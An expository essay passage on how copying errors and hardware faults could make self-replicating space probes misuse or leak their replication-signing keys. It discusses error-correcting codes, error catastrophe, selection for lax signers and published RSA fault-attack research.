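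Besides limiting each key's authority, the origin can make a stolen key less useful by never putting the same key in more than one machine. Anderson and Kuhn advise designers to make sure that breaking into a moderate number of accessible devices won't be disastrous for the whole system. The blockchain network Secret stored the same master key in the protected hardware of every machine that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues broke into a single machine and obtained the key to the entire network's confidential data.

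## How a mutated probe could come to misuse its key

Copying errors and radiation mutate a probe by changing its design or software at random, whereas a captor searches for the particular change that will give him signatures. Most random changes to a signature scheme stop it working, so a mutated probe will usually lose its authority to license anything. It becomes dangerous if the error leaves the key intact but damages the part that decides when to use it.

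### Errors that disable a key

Suppose radiation flips one bit of a probe's private key. The probe can still produce signatures, but they no longer match the public key in its certificate, so every verifier rejects them. To do harm, the altered key would have to match another probe's key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so even with 100 billion certified keys in the fleet, the chance that a random value matches one of them is about 1 in 10^66. The mutated probe would also need the other probe's certificate chain.

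A flipped bit in a certificate also invalidates the probe's licences, even if it happens to raise the copy budget from 1,000 to 9,192.

### Errors that leave the key working

No other machine signs the probe's record of how many licences it has issued. Suppose a signing module may sign 1,000 licences and has signed 999. In binary, 999 is 1111100111. If the first digit flips to 0, the record becomes 487, and the module will sign 512 licences too many with a genuine key. Burning a fuse for each signature is safer, because a fuse that fails by accident counts as used and only reduces the number of licences the probe can sign.

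The rule for signing is just as vulnerable to mutation. On Intel's common processors, the instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit could make a module sign every request that failed its checks and refuse every request that passed them.

The module may also work perfectly but receive false information from the main computer. If the inspection camera fails and the software treats a missing picture as a pass, the module will license defective children.

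| What the error changes | What follows | Whether a verifier elsewhere notices |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | The probe's signatures fail | Yes |
| Certificate chain | The probe's licences fail | Yes |
| Instruction tape | The design hash no longer matches | Yes, if it checks the tape |
| Record of licences issued | The probe signs too many valid licences | Only by comparing several chains |
| Rule for signing | The probe signs valid licences that it should have refused | No |
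| Inspection of the child | The probe licenses a defective child | Only by inspecting the child |

### What error-correcting codes protect

Engineers have good methods for keeping a blueprint intact. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose error-correcting codes to stop self-replicating machines on the Moon from evolving. The simplest code stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit has an independent 1 in a million chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 3 times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 10^17.

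Repetition wastes memory, so spacecraft use codes that need less of it. One of them, a Reed-Solomon code, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. That takes 14 per cent more memory, compared with 200 per cent for two extra copies. Engineers can also put one code inside another. Ellery and Eiben say that this can achieve any desired error rate, but it takes more memory.

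They report that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in 10^9, and they want one in 10^15 for a population of up to a million machines. One of the blueprint memories in Freitas's probe holds a little over a terabyte. At one error in 10^9 bits, each copy would contain about 9,000 wrong bits. Even at one in 10^15, about one copy in a hundred would contain a wrong bit.

The design hash catches the errors that the codes miss. A damaged tape has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing the right hash, so a working verifier will reject it and the parent can make another copy. For errors on the tape, Tipler is right to expect that engineers could make mutants stillborn, and Wiley is right that a checksum might be enough. Wiley cites the vast amounts of data that computers store, copy and transmit with almost no uncorrected errors. But even if the tape is perfect, the processor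 that reads it may be faulty, and so may the processor that computes the hash.

Voting can protect running logic as well as stored data. Ellery and Eiben suggest it for safety-critical functions such as a limit on the number of generations, and they use the Space Shuttle's five computers as a model. A probe could have three circuits check each request and sign only if at least two approved it or, to be more cautious, only if all three did. Voting helps less if one factory built all the circuits with the same flaw.

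In Ellery and Eiben's machine, the running logic may differ from the blueprint. The machine uses analogue neural networks, circuits whose behaviour depends on the strengths of their connections. The designers want to fix those strengths in advance so that the machine can't learn anything unexpected, but they concede that each machine needs some adjustment for variations in manufacture. A hash signed at home can't cover adjustments that a distant factory makes later, so the signing rule belongs in digital logic that needs no tuning.

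Ellery and Eiben expect some divergence in a growing population even with all their safeguards, which include cutting off scarce materials. They say their results could be read as showing that the codes would have "slowed evolution rather than halted it".

### Errors in the factory's tools

A probe can also deteriorate while its data stay perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, starts from the fact that ribosomes in living cells make the proteins for new ribosomes, so an inaccurate ribosome can produce less accurate successors. If accuracy falls below a critical level, errors build up until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above that level, where the error rate settles at a stable value.

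Machine tools that make machine tools could suffer the same decline through small errors in cutting, welding and weighing. Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's function. After n generations, the remaining function is

S = 0.95^n

and the time in years to build a copy is

T = 425 / (S − 0.1).

Copying takes about 500 years at first and becomes impossible when S falls to 0.1, after 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

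Kowald chose the 5 per cent loss as an illustration. He accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to, because high precision slows copying and mortal designers want results within a few lifetimes. This argument is weak for an origin that issues certificates meant to last tens of thousands of years, since it already plans far beyond any lifetime.

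An error catastrophe does not reliably protect the origin, because in the model a declining lineage can produce dozens of generations of defective probes before it eventually dies out. By generation 20, probes retain only 36 per cent of their original function and take about 1,640 years to make a copy. If the cameras and checking circuits decline faster than the furnaces and cutting tools, those probes will keep building and licensing children that they can no longer inspect properly.

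Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that layered codes and a limit on generations would eliminate the error catastrophe. Layered codes don't address the decline Kowald describes, which happens "without a single bit being changed". A limit on generations could stop a lineage before it declined far, but it wouldn't keep the tools accurate in the meantime. Ellery also suggests precision measurement and calibration, which addresses the tools, but he gives it only one sentence.

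Calibration works only if the standard doesn't come from the parent, because a gauge copied from the parent's gauge carries the same error. A particular kind of atom emits the same wavelengths of light at every star, so a probe can measure lengths against those instead.

The signing rule needs an independent standard too. The origin could put sample requests on the tape, some sound and some with a single fault, along with the correct answers. Each new module would have to answer them all correctly before it received a certificate, and again at intervals after that. If the samples were for a star that doesn't exist, any licence signed by mistake would be useless. This test suits mutated probes better than captured ones, because a random fault won't make a module behave well only during tests.

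### How many failures to expect

If each copying event has a chance p of producing a probe with a working key and a broken rule for using it, then N events will produce N × p such probes on average. For Wiley's 100 billion events and a chance of 1 in a trillion,

100,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.1.

If errors are independent, the chance that even one such probe appears anywhere in the Galaxy is then just under 10 per cent. If p is 1 in a billion, the expected number of such probes is 100.

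The origin couldn't confirm by testing that p was as low as 1 in a trillion. To be 95 per cent sure that p was no higher, it would have to make about 3 trillion copies without a failure, thirty times as many as the whole mission requires. It would have to estimate p from the failure rates of the parts instead. If two safeguards each fail once in a million copies, and fail independently, both will fail in 1 copy in a trillion. But if a common cause disables both once in a billion copies, the expected number of failures over the mission rises from 0.1 to about 100.

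Counting only copying events also leaves out damage during a probe's working life. If 100 billion probes each work for 1,000 years, they accumulate 100 trillion years of operation. A failure rate of 1 in a trillion per probe per year would produce another 100 failures.

Most of these failures would be small, because a single faulty probe with a slow factory may build only a few extra children before it wears out. The danger is much greater if the children inherit the fault.

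### Why selection favours careless signers

Probes that become too willing to sign leave many more descendants than probes that become too reluctant. So even if errors make signing stricter far more often than looser, the looser lineages will still come to outnumber the stricter ones over many generations.

The population in Ellery's scheme triples with each generation. Suppose an inherited fault in the count makes each probe in one lineage build three children instead of two, so that this lineage quadruples with each generation. After 20 generations, one unmutated probe would have become 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) probes, and one mutated probe would have become 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion), 315 times as many. Verifiers that check one chain at a time would accept all the mutated lineage's licences.

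A mutant that appears later needs more time to catch up. If it starts as one probe among 1.6 million honest ones, its descendants need about 50 generations to equal them in number, or 30,000 years at 600 years per generation. Both calculations assume an unlimited supply of stars, but 1.1 trillion probes would be eleven for every star in the Galaxy. Limiting the copies made at each star would do little at stars where every probe descends from the mutant and miscounts in the same way.

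Published models of mutated probes assume that a probe's copies inherit its mutation. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, studies predator probes, which consume other probes for raw material. His simulations begin with predators and ordinary probes already present at one star. His equations contain no term for mutation, so each kind produces only its own kind.

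Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model mutation as a fixed fraction of the original probes turning into predators in each unit of time, with none turning back. They find that the mutants replace the originals even if the mutation happens only once, because the mutants then multiply on their own. As in Forgan's model, every descendant inherits the change in full, and no machine checks a child before starting it.

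Signed licensing is meant to make that assumption false. If the fault is on the tape, the design hash exposes it before the next copy starts. But a worn tool could put the same flaw in every module it makes, and in the tools it makes for the child's factory. A parent could also pass on a bad setting, such as the pass threshold for inspections, if it copies its own settings into the child instead of using those on the tape. The origin can prevent this by requiring every child to start from the tape's settings.

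Chen and colleagues also consider linked functions that a single mutation can change together. They discuss a "kill" code that would stop a probe from gathering resources once it had changed too much to recognise the originals as its own kind. They advise against it because the link could create predators that feed only on the originals, which would slow the growth of the whole population. An origin that wants to limit its probes need not object to slower growth, but it should still be wary of linked functions. If the circuit that signs licences also tests whether the signing rule works, one fault can disable both.

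### Signatures that reveal the key

A random fault can also expose the signing key. In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that one arithmetic mistake while signing with RSA may reveal the private key in the signature.

In the earlier RSA example, the public key was 3233 and 17, the message hashed to 2790, and the correct signature was 65. Since 3233 is 61 × 53, the signer can save time by computing the signature's remainder for each factor and combining the two. The correct remainders are 4 for 61 and 12 for 53. If a fault turns the 12 into 13, combining 4 and 13 gives the signature 1285.

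Anyone who checks 1285 with the public key gets 2485 instead of 2790. The difference is 305, which is a multiple of 61 because the signer did the part of the calculation for 61 correctly. The largest number that divides both 305 and 3233 is 61, and anyone who has that factor can work out the private key.

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed how to recover an RSA key by comparing a faulty signature with a correct one for the same message. Arjen Lenstra then pointed out that an attacker who knows the message needs only the faulty signature. The recipient of a replication licence always knows the message, so a single faulty licence could expose an RSA key.

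This happens on the internet without an attacker causing the fault. In *Open to a fault*, Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues examined billions of signatures and found that apparent hardware faults had been exposing the private keys behind website certificates for years. In *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices*, Ryan, He and colleagues (2023) extended the search to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. An SSH server signs a message that depends on a secret shared with the user, so experts had believed an eavesdropper couldn't exploit a faulty signature. Ryan and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper can recover the server's private key because the unknown part of the message is short compared with the key.

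| SSH records from internet-wide scans | Number |
|---|---|
| Records with a public key and a signature | 3.2 billion |
| RSA signatures among them | 1.25 billion |
| RSA signatures that failed to verify | 593,671 |
| Failed signatures that revealed the private key | 4,962 |
| Different private keys recovered | 189 |

About one RSA signature in 250,000 revealed its key, but that average is a poor guide to probes because devices from one manufacturer, Zyxel, produced 98 per cent of the signatures that revealed keys. Most of the affected Zyxel devices never produced a correct signature in the data, which suggests permanent hardware failure. Only one of some 450,000 Cisco devices revealed its key, and it later signed correctly.

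The owners mostly didn't react. Half of the exposed keys stayed in use for about four months or more after the first revealing signature, and one for over seven years. A station 1,000 light years from home could use an exposed key for much longer, since it might have no other sign that anything was wrong.

The standard remedy is for the signer to check each signature with its own public key and release only those that pass. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, has included protection against these faults since 2001. Ryan and colleagues don't say how much work the check adds, but for RSA it is a few per cent, because a typical public key makes checking much quicker than signing. With the compact schemes in use today, checking can take two or three times as long as signing, but an ordinary computer still finishes in about a millisecond. That delay is negligible for a probe that signs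 a few licences in 500 years.

The check isn't enough for SLH-DSA, which contains many one-time keys arranged in layers of trees. The keys in one layer sign the tops of the trees below. A fault while the signer builds a lower tree can give that tree a different top. The key above then signs two different values over time, which is the same mistake as reusing a one-time key. The faulty signature may still verify. The signer would have to calculate each signature twice and compare the results. It should use a separate circuit for each calculation, since a permanent fault in one circuit could give the same wrong answer both times.

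Each rejected signature may also reduce the probe's authority, because a module that advances its counter before signing loses one licence from its allowance whenever a signature fails the check. With a permanent fault like those in the Zyxel devices, the module could use up all 1,000 licences without releasing any. Designers could make the module stop after three failures in a row, so that the probe can ask a nearby station to certify a replacement.
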